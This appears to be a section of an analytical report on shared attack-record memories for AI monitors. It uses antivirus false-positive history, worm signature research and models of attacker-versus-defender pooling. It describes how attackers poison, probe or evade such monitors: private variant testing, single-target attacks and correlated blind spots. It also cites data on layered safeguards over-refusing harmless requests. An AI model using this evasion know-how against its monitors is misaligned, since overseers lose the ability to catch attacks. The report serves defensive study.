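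### How false records spread between antivirus companies

In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab showed how quickly companies copy one another's mistakes. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes how Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, made its own product flag ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, the scanning service that the coronavirus coalition later used. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging the same ten files. Kaspersky blamed much of this on product tests, which make a scanner look worse if it doesn't flag what its rivals flag.

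ESET, a competitor, thought the experiment exaggerated the problem. Its *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) points out that several companies flagged only one or two of the files, and that one company called them suspicious rather than malicious. But it also mentions at least two products that reportedly went on to flag a different harmless program built with the same tools. If so, the false records had started to affect files that nobody had reported.

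Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test. Its chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it had sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and told it they were clean. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and half of all the products had done so within a week.

Digital signatures would not have stopped these false records from spreading, because the records really did come from Kaspersky.

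Other people have since spread false records on purpose. In 2012 and 2013, someone slightly altered legitimate files and reported them to VirusTotal, and antivirus programs began flagging legitimate files as malicious (ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations*). Anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had done this to its rivals. The company denied it and said an unknown party had tricked it in November 2012 into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

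Attackers can also try to get something dangerous classed as safe. The Hacker News cites a report by the security company Check Point about a group of VirusTotal accounts that worked together to do this with malicious files.

### The precedent of computer worms

In the 2000s, researchers built systems that wrote and applied attack records automatically, because some worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread too fast for people to respond. The systems collected suspicious network traffic, looked for patterns that the copies of a worm had in common, and blocked any traffic containing those patterns. Researchers call such a pattern a signature (unrelated to digital signatures).

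The early systems worked very well, but Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) explained that the systems had not yet faced attackers who adapted. They were not widely used, so worm writers had no reason to vary their worms, and the copies of a worm were nearly identical. Newsome and colleagues expected this to change, as it had when spammers learned to make their emails look legitimate.

Besides avoiding the signatures, attackers could manipulate the system that generates them. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* describes how an attacker could make the defenders' own system block harmless traffic and cut off the network it was supposed to protect, without having to break into anything.

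Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that, under common assumptions, any method of finding patterns, however good, must make at least a certain number of mistakes when an adversary influences what it learns from. The proof doesn't directly cover language models, but a monitor that retrains automatically on flagged messages has the same weakness, because attackers can send messages designed to be flagged.

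### Checking and correcting records

ESET said each company should check a record for itself before using it. Antivirus companies do this partly by testing updates on software they know to be harmless. Kaspersky has kept a collection of such software for this purpose since the early 1990s, as its founder describes in *Fighting false positives* (2012). Companies can also pool information about harmless files. Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) describes a scheme that alerts security companies when their products flag legitimate software.

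A collection of harmless messages would help AI services too, but it would cover less of what they receive. Many people use identical copies of a program, whereas most messages to a chatbot are new. The messages are also private, so members may not be able to share them.

A shared memory can also repeat a person's mistake many times. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes one such case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Meta keeps banks of banned images and automatically removes copies from Facebook. A reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon criticising police violence to one of these banks, and Facebook removed it wherever it appeared, including from a 16-month-old comment. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won.

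Meta had two safeguards against this. Two reviewers had to agree before an image went into the bank, and an automatic alert told engineers when many appeals succeeded. The alert worked, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank, and Meta removed it only after the Board selected the case.

The appeals had restored individual posts without correcting the record that caused the removals. The Board recommended that Meta review a record when appeals against it often succeed, limit how long such reviews take, and publish error rates. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta replied that it was building ways to send such images back for review and testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of false positives. A shared attack memory would also need to tell every member that has used a false record to undo its effects. This is easy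 for members that only look records up, but those that trained a classifier on the record may have to retrain it.

### Leaks

The more members a memory has, the harder it is to keep secret. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, a memory with six members has about a 6% chance of leaking. With 100 members, the chance is 63%.

A leak does the most damage before everyone has blocked the attack, because attackers can still use the method against defenders who haven't. After that, attackers mainly learn from the record which method to avoid.

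In 2025, hackers may have used an alert that Microsoft shared with security companies to exploit a flaw in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents. Through a programme, Microsoft gives about 100 security companies details of flaws in its products up to five days before the public hears of them (Red Hot Cyber, 2025). It notified members about the SharePoint flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*). Attacks had begun by 7 July. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, but the attackers found a way round it and the company had to issue another (ProPublica).

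The timing made people suspect a leak but doesn't prove one. A researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, and the attackers could also have discovered it themselves.

After investigating, Microsoft restricted members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). These members no longer get code that demonstrates a flaw. Windows Central reports that they get a general description at the same time as the patch. Their customers have therefore lost the head start the programme was meant to give.

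An attacker can also learn from a memory without stealing it, by submitting attacks and seeing which ones it recognises. Criminals have used VirusTotal to do this, changing their malicious software until no scanner detects it. But VirusTotal passes uploaded files to security companies, so each test gives the defenders a copy. Graziano, Canali and colleagues found that software from famous attacks had reached a public testing service months or even years before anyone detected it in use. Defenders could have learned about those attacks much earlier if they had recognised the files as malicious.

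Some criminals moved to private services to avoid exposing their software. One of the largest, AVCheck, tested software against many antivirus programs without alerting their makers (TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*). Police from the Netherlands, the US and Finland took it offline in May 2025. According to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, the investigation also produced evidence about the people who ran and used it.

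This is a reason to keep the memory on a central server rather than give every member a copy. The server can record each query and look for someone who keeps submitting slightly different versions of an attack. An attacker with a copy can test attacks against it without being seen, as AVCheck's customers did. The drawbacks of a central server are that each lookup takes longer, the operator learns something about members' messages even if members send only fingerprints, and all members lose the memory if the server fails.

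Members can also share in stages, sending full details first to services that need them to repair the same weakness and telling everyone else once the repair is ready. If six services wait two extra days for a record of an attack already in use against them, the delay adds 12 service-days of exposure. The delay may be worthwhile if few people know the attack, but not if it is already on a public website.

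### Shared blind spots

If ten services use the same model as a monitor and train it on the same records, an attack that gets past one will probably get past all ten. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

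Later studies measured how much this weakens a group's judgement. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. The nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones, and the last four models added very little.

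Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Errors in judging answers may not predict which attacks a monitor misses, but they show how much correlation could matter. If two monitors each miss a share p of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss an attack is

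p² + ρp(1 − p)

The table uses correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured and assumes that each monitor misses 5% of attacks.

| Pair of monitors | Correlation | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| A leading model and a smaller open-weight model | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| Identical | 1 | 5% |

Pairing a leading model with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, makes their errors more independent, but weaker models also make more errors. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five open-weight ones, the votes contained about twice as much independent information as those of the six alone. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models named above did slightly better on their own, at 93.3%.

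Majority voting can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A group of monitors could catch an attack that only one of them recognises by blocking every message that any monitor flags, but this would also block more harmless messages. If seven monitors each independently flag 1% of harmless messages, the group would block 6.8% of them.

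Safeguards used together can refuse far more harmless requests than their individual settings suggest. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around two small, older models and set most of the safeguards to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. On one set of harmless test requests, the seven together refused 83%, whereas tests of each safeguard alone had suggested they would refuse 60%.

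They got little extra protection in return. One classifier cut the success rate of an automated attack from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect. The classifier did worse against a second type of attack, which succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested whether the safeguards shared weaknesses. The attacks tended to succeed on the same harmful requests whichever safeguard they faced, but two separate attacks on a model with no safeguards overlapped about as much. Most of the overlap arose because models give in to some requests more easily than others. They therefore found no sign that particular safeguards share a blind spot, but they did not show that the safeguards fail independently.

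A group can keep some variety among its monitors by sharing all its records but letting members train different kinds. This takes more work than giving everyone the same good classifier, and members with weaker monitors will miss some attacks that the best one would have caught.

### Old records

Even good records cause some false positives, and these add up as records accumulate. Suppose each record wrongly matches one in 10 million harmless messages. In a group that receives 10 million messages a day, one record blocks about one harmless message a day, which hardly anyone would notice. But 10,000 such records block about 10,000 harmless messages a day, a false positive rate of 0.1%.

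A record can also become wrong because people start using AI differently. For example, it might describe messages that tell a model to run a series of commands without asking for permission. Few harmless users would have written this to a chatbot in 2023, but programmers now write it to coding agents every day.

A growing memory also takes longer to search and can outgrow the software that uses it. Cloudflare (2025), which handles traffic for many websites, rebuilds its bot-detection file every few minutes and sends it across its whole network, because attackers keep changing their tactics. The file normally listed about 60 features of internet traffic, and the software could handle 200. On 18 November 2025, a database change filled the file with duplicates and pushed it over that limit. The software crashed, and many websites showed error pages for about three hours. An older version, which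 some customers still used, kept running but scored all traffic as bots, so customers who blocked bots also blocked their human visitors.

Nobody had attacked Cloudflare, and the duplicates contained no false information. The company planned to check its own files as strictly as files from users and to add more switches to turn off a feature everywhere at once. A shared attack memory that sends out updates within minutes needs similar protections.

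A group can limit growth by letting records expire. If it adds 20 records a day and removes any that have matched nothing for 90 days, it will hold at most 1,800 unused records. But this rule keeps some of the most harmful records, because a record that blocks a newly popular harmless use keeps matching requests. Members therefore also have to review the records that match most often, starting with those that lead to successful appeals.

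Expiry can also remove records that still work. An attack may have disappeared only because everyone blocks it, and it could return when they stop. Members can reduce this risk by letting expired records keep flagging messages without blocking them, and by testing new monitors against all old attacks, as Sangfor does. The first few uses of a returning attack may still get through before someone restores the record.

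### Waiting for confirmation

A group could require several members to confirm an attack before anyone blocks it. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag about 10,000 of 10 million harmless messages. If two such monitors make independent errors, both will flag only about ten of the same messages. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.42, like those of leading models from different companies, both will flag about 4,200.

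Confirmation is even weaker evidence if members copy one another. After Kaspersky's experiment, a file might have appeared to have 15 independent confirmations when some had copied the first. Members should therefore test a record themselves before they confirm it.

Requiring several independent detections also delays the response. In the example of ten services, one more service detects the attack each day after Wednesday, so requiring two detections adds one day and requiring three adds two. If an attack targets only one service, a second detection might never come. The coronavirus coalition had this problem with its ten-scanner rule.

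### Trial runs and local decisions

A service can also test a new record on live traffic by checking which messages it would have blocked, without actually blocking any. But a short trial can miss rare errors. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), several models used as filters raised no false alarms on 125 harmless messages. By the paper's calculation, the true rate could still be as high as 2.9%, or 290,000 false alarms among 10 million messages.

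By the same method, if a trial on n harmless messages produces no false alarms, the false-alarm rate is probably below about 3.7 / n. The table shows how long such a trial would take.

| Highest acceptable rate | Harmless messages needed | At 10 million a day | At 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,700 | 32 seconds | 9 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 37 million | 4 days | 10 years |

A memory with 10,000 records needs the stricter limit. A small service could never test against that limit alone, so it benefits from sharing trials with larger members. But those members may receive different kinds of harmless message. A record that causes no trouble on a general chatbot could block much of the traffic on a service that trains security staff.

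The attack continues to work during the trial. In the ten-services example, four extra days would extend the exposure window from four days to eight. A service can immediately block close copies of the known attack, which harmless users are unlikely to send, while it tests the broader rule. This shortens the window for that part of the attack family.

Members can also set their own thresholds. A bank whose agent makes payments might block anything that loosely resembles a known prompt injection, while a service for security students might block only close matches. A false record then does less damage, because some members ignore it. But attackers can keep using a real method against the members most hesitant to block it, so the exposure window stays open until the last of them acts.

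## Under what conditions does the defenders' pooling outrun the attackers'?

Pooling lets defenders notice attacks sooner. But once a few defenders share records, updating their monitors takes up most of the time that an attack keeps working. To stay ahead of attackers who also pool, defenders have to update quickly or make new attacks harder to find. It is uncertain whether attacks do get harder to find. The best evidence comes from ordinary software flaws, which AI systems found in large numbers in 2026.

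### Counting the attacks that work

Suppose attackers find λ new attack families a day, and each keeps working for an average of W days. The average number working at any moment is then λW. In the same way, if two customers enter a shop every minute and each stays for 13 minutes, there are 26 inside on average.

W is the average exposure window, and it has two parts. First, somebody has to notice the attack. A deployment that detects attacks at a rate μ of 0.1 a day needs ten days on average. If K deployments share records, only one of them has to notice, which takes 1/(Kμ) days if they detect attacks independently. After that, they all need d days to update. So

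W = 1/(Kμ) + d

| Deployments (K) | New families a day (λ) | Update delay (d) | Window (W) | Open families (λW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 days | 13 days | 26 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 days | 3.5 days | 7 |
| 200 | 2 | 3 days | 3.05 days | 6.1 |
| 200 | 20 | 3 days | 3.05 days | 61 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.1 days | 0.15 days | 3 |

Going from one deployment to 20 closes 19 families, but adding another 180 deployments closes only about one more. However many members join, the number of open families can't fall below λd, which is six with two new families a day and a three-day update delay. Detection and updating take equally long when K = 1/(μd), or about 3.3 members here. With four or more members, defenders gain more from halving the update delay than from doubling the membership.

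If attackers discover families ten times as fast, the number open rises from 6.1 to 61. Adding members would hardly reduce that number, but cutting the delay from three days to 2.4 hours would bring it down to three. Sangfor's automatic updates take about 16 hours. With 20 deployments and two new families a day, that delay would leave about 2.3 families open.

### How much faster discovery can pooling offset?

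Pooling shortens the window by a factor of

(1/μ + d) / (1/(Kμ) + d)

When both sides pool, fewer families are open than when neither does, as long as the attackers' pooling speeds up discovery by less than this factor. Above that factor, the defenders are worse off. The table shows the break-even speed-up for μ = 0.1.

| Update delay | 20 members | 200 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
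| 3 days | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 day | 7.3 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 0.1 days | 17 | 67 | 101 |

In the earlier search among 1,000 approaches, sharing made a hundred copies about twice as fast if they chose at random, which defenders could offset even with a three-day delay. If the copies had identical habits, sharing made them 91 times as fast, and 200 members would have to update within about an hour and a half to offset that. The second case is extreme, but it shows that how quickly defenders must update depends heavily on what the attackers' copies would have done without a channel.

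Defenders can stay ahead in this sense and still be unsafe, because an attacker needs only one open family. If discoveries come at random times, the chance that none is open is e^(−λW), which is about 0.1% with an average of seven open and 5% with three. With two new families a day, having no working attack 90% of the time would require a window of about 76 minutes. Even 200 deployments would need 72 of those minutes to notice the attack, leaving four for the update.

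Holding W steady is not a durable advantage either, because if attackers find twice as many families, twice as many are open.

### Worms and shared filters

After the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated similar worms in *Internet Quarantine* to work out how fast a shared defence has to be. They tested two defences, a shared blacklist of infected computers' addresses and a shared filter that recognised the worm's content. Their reaction time, like W, included the time to detect the attack, spread the news and switch on the defence.

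To stop the worm, blacklists had to block each infected computer within 20 minutes. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and roughly one in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer. An infected computer that probed ten random addresses a second would therefore take about 20 minutes to find a victim. If defenders blocked it sooner, it would infect fewer than one other computer on average, and the worm would die out.

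Filters could take up to two hours to react, because one filter stopped every infected computer, including those nobody had identified. Against a faster worm that sent 100 probes a second, filters had to react within 18 minutes and blacklists within three. At 1,000 probes a second, even filters had only about two minutes.

These figures assume that every computer on the internet received the defence at the same moment. When Moore and colleagues dropped that assumption, coverage mattered as much as speed. With a two-hour reaction time, a Code-Red-like worm infected over a quarter of the vulnerable computers within a day, even when 75% of the internet's component networks had filters on their customer networks. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because those providers carried most of the traffic between other networks.

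Against a worm sending 100 probes a second, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. They covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but the worm could spread through the rest.

Like a large internet provider, a company that supplies one model to thousands of services can protect them all at once, by updating the monitor on its own servers. It can't do the same for people who run a downloaded copy of a model, so an attack can keep working on those copies long after every member of a sharing group has blocked it.

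Worms grew exponentially because every victim became another attacker. A jailbroken chatbot doesn't start attacking other chatbots, although an agent that follows a prompt injection might pass it on. Moore and colleagues cite designs for faster worms that researchers feared at the time, in which a worm carries a list of all its targets or its copies divide a list among themselves. Rough estimates suggested that such worms could do as much as Code-Red within minutes. Pooled copies of a model resemble these worms because they can skip the search for a method when they read a working attack in shared notes.

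Filters were a stopgap until owners of vulnerable computers repaired the underlying flaw, which took most of them 16 days. Thousands had still not done so after six weeks. Moore and colleagues favoured filters partly because recognising a worm is much easier than understanding the flaw it uses. For AI services too, d can be short for a crude block and much longer for a proper repair.

### Attacks that break the assumptions

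The formula assumes that every attack family threatens every deployment. If an attacker uses a family against a single service, only that service can notice it, and the window is 13 days however many members the group has. If this is true of 20% of families, the number of open families for a group of 20 members rises from 7 to 10.8. Single-target families account for nearly half of that total, although each threatens only one service. An attacker who wants to keep a valuable method usable can deliberately limit it to one target.

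Attackers could also use a different version of the same attack on each target. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm which keeps changing its content might need a new signature for every infected computer, in which case a filter would be no better than a blacklist. A monitor that has learned the attack's method rather than its wording avoids this problem.

Members with similar monitors also add less to the pool than members with independent ones. If 20 services share so many blind spots that they detect attacks no faster than two independent services would, W is eight days and 16 families are open.

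Some records help more than the formula accounts for, because they also block families that attackers have not found yet. If half of the attackers' discoveries were already blocked, λ would fall from two to one and the number of open families would halve. This benefit does not depend on the update delay, but it may be small, since Sangfor's updates helped much less against threats they were not made for.

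Updates can also fail. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw. If 7% of monitor updates failed and defenders had to start again each time, the average window would be only about 8% longer.

Attacks that nobody notices worsen the average much more. If defenders never detect 1% of families, and attackers find two families a day, undetected families accumulate at a rate of one every 50 days. After a year there are about seven, which equals the number of detectable families that 20 members leave open.

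Some secret software flaws last for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, examines more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from an unnamed private group. On average, an exploit lasted an estimated 6.9 years before somebody outside the group found and disclosed the flaw. If the undetected 1% of attack families lasted as long, about 50 of them would eventually be open at once.

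Even these attacks don't last forever. Researchers who develop exploits told Ablon and Bogart that exploits usually stop working because the software changes, and less often because someone else finds the flaw. Replacing an AI model may similarly stop attacks that its developer never knew about.

The number of open families also matters less when one success does irreversible harm. Suppose each open family has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of helping someone do such harm. The chance that this happens within a year is 61% with 26 families open, 23% with seven and 10% with three.

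That calculation applies only if the harm builds up over time. If a single harmful answer is enough to do the damage, as Peng and colleagues warned, even a fast update comes too late. Defenders then need to keep attackers from finding as many working attacks, or to have a separate safeguard that those attacks do not defeat.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

If the supply of attacks is limited, defenders can reduce λ by finding attacks before attackers do and blocking them. People have argued about this for ordinary software for more than 20 years. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla cites an argument that defenders have to work much harder to prevent a single break-in than a dedicated attacker does to achieve one, because the attacker needs only one flaw. He also cites an argument that testing large systems quickly brings diminishing returns once the obvious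 bugs are gone.

One way to judge the supply of flaws is to measure how often two parties independently find the same one. If this happens often, a defender who repairs a flaw has a good chance of preventing an attacker from using it.

Outsiders rarely found and disclosed the flaws held by RAND's private group. They typically disclosed 0.9% of the group's stock over 90 days and 5.8% over a year. Over the full 14 years, they disclosed 40%.

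Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got higher figures in *Taking Stock*, using public records and one internal Google database. They counted serious flaws that at least two parties had reported separately.

| Software | Flaws in sample | Reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
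| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures from October 2017. The first version, published in July, had rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox because it included some duplicates that Google's testing software generated automatically and some that came from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

Even the corrected figures probably leave out many rediscoveries. Once a repair is public, hardly anyone reports the flaw again, and criminals don't report flaws at all. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them.

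The two studies also measured different things. RAND compared a private stock of exploits, chosen for use in attacks, with what the public found. Herr and colleagues compared people who reported flaws to the same software makers and were probably often looking in the same places. An attacker with unusual skills may be more like the holders of the private stock, and one who uses common tools more like the people in the second study.

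For Chrome and Android, over 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. A company that waits several months to repair a flaw therefore gets little benefit from hearing about it early.

Ablon and Bogart note that a low rediscovery rate could mean either that flaws are very common or that they are very hard to find. If flaws are common, an attacker who loses one soon finds another. If they are hard to find, each repair may set the attacker back months.

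### What AI changed in 2026

Duplicate reports became much more common in 2026. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote that reports had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day, most of them correct (quoted in Willison 2026). Duplicates, in which different people using similar tools found the same bug, now arrived daily, which Tarreau said had "never happened before".

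Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that by May, Torvalds, the founder of Linux, considered the project's private security list almost unmanageable because of duplicate reports. According to new Linux documentation, several researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* reports his conclusion that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time.

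Controlled tests also found a lot of overlap. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten cheap models to find 95 real flaws that their company's AI system had already found. The best model found 65 in four passes. When the models were also given a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and none found 11 others. One pass by each of the four best models was expected to find 68, slightly more than four passes by the best one, because the models missed partly different flaws.

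*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three models could find six flaws linked to Anthropic's more powerful Claude Mythos. Each model made 18 attempts. GPT-5.5 found three of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight model Kimi K2 found none. These results probably overstate what an attacker could do, because the researchers told the models which files to examine.

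A defender with early access to the strongest model can therefore find some flaws before most attackers can. Lbath and colleagues' review suggests that this lead is short. Within months, open-weight models matched the autonomy of earlier systems in finding and confirming flaws. Repairs can take longer than that to reach users. According to one study cited in the review, companies can need more than six months to install a repair on 90% of their machines. A company that runs an AI service on its own servers avoids this delay.

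Lbath and colleagues also compared predictions about AI with a decade of public records. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and reports of serious bugs that were at least ten years old became several times as frequent. But the times from report to repair and from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. In the formula's terms, discovery has sped up and d has not fallen. However, people reported most of these flaws to get them repaired, so the doubling doesn't mean that attackers had twice as many to use.

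### Do attacks run out?

In April 2026 Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Mozilla reasons that attackers, who need only one flaw, had the advantage when finding one took months of expert work. If a model can find all such flaws cheaply, the defender can repair them first. Mozilla had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found.

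A tool may stop finding flaws because it has reached its own limit, even if many flaws remain. Mozilla's search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 led to repairs for 22 flaws. A later search with the next model found about 12 times as many, though it may also have been more thorough in other ways. Duplicate reports don't show that few flaws remain either, because everyone's tools may find the same ones.

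Earlier research on human searches was also divided. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear decline in mature software and another that found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of careful checking. They call the question open.

Even a finite supply of flaws lasts indefinitely if developers keep adding to it. Herr and colleagues say that repairs may slowly reduce the total or may only keep pace with the new flaws that updates introduce. Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs could then grow more complex faster than tools get better at finding them.

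AI services change more than most software. A new model has different weights, so it may comply with requests that the old one refused. If it can read images, browse the web or remember earlier conversations, attackers have new places to hide instructions. A jailbreak is also harder to fix completely than a faulty line of code, because attackers can keep rewording it.

Suppose a new model starts with 100 attack families that nobody has found, and each month defenders find and block 20% of those that remain. After three months 51 are left, and after a year seven. If the developer replaces the model every three months and each new one brings 100 undiscovered families of its own, the number never falls below 51.

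Old attack records help if some of the attacks also work on the new model. If the records let the monitor block half of the 100 attack families from the first day, defenders start with 50 left to block and have 26 left after three months. A developer could check how far this holds by running its stored attacks against each new model before release, then counting how many of the attacks people find later are really new.
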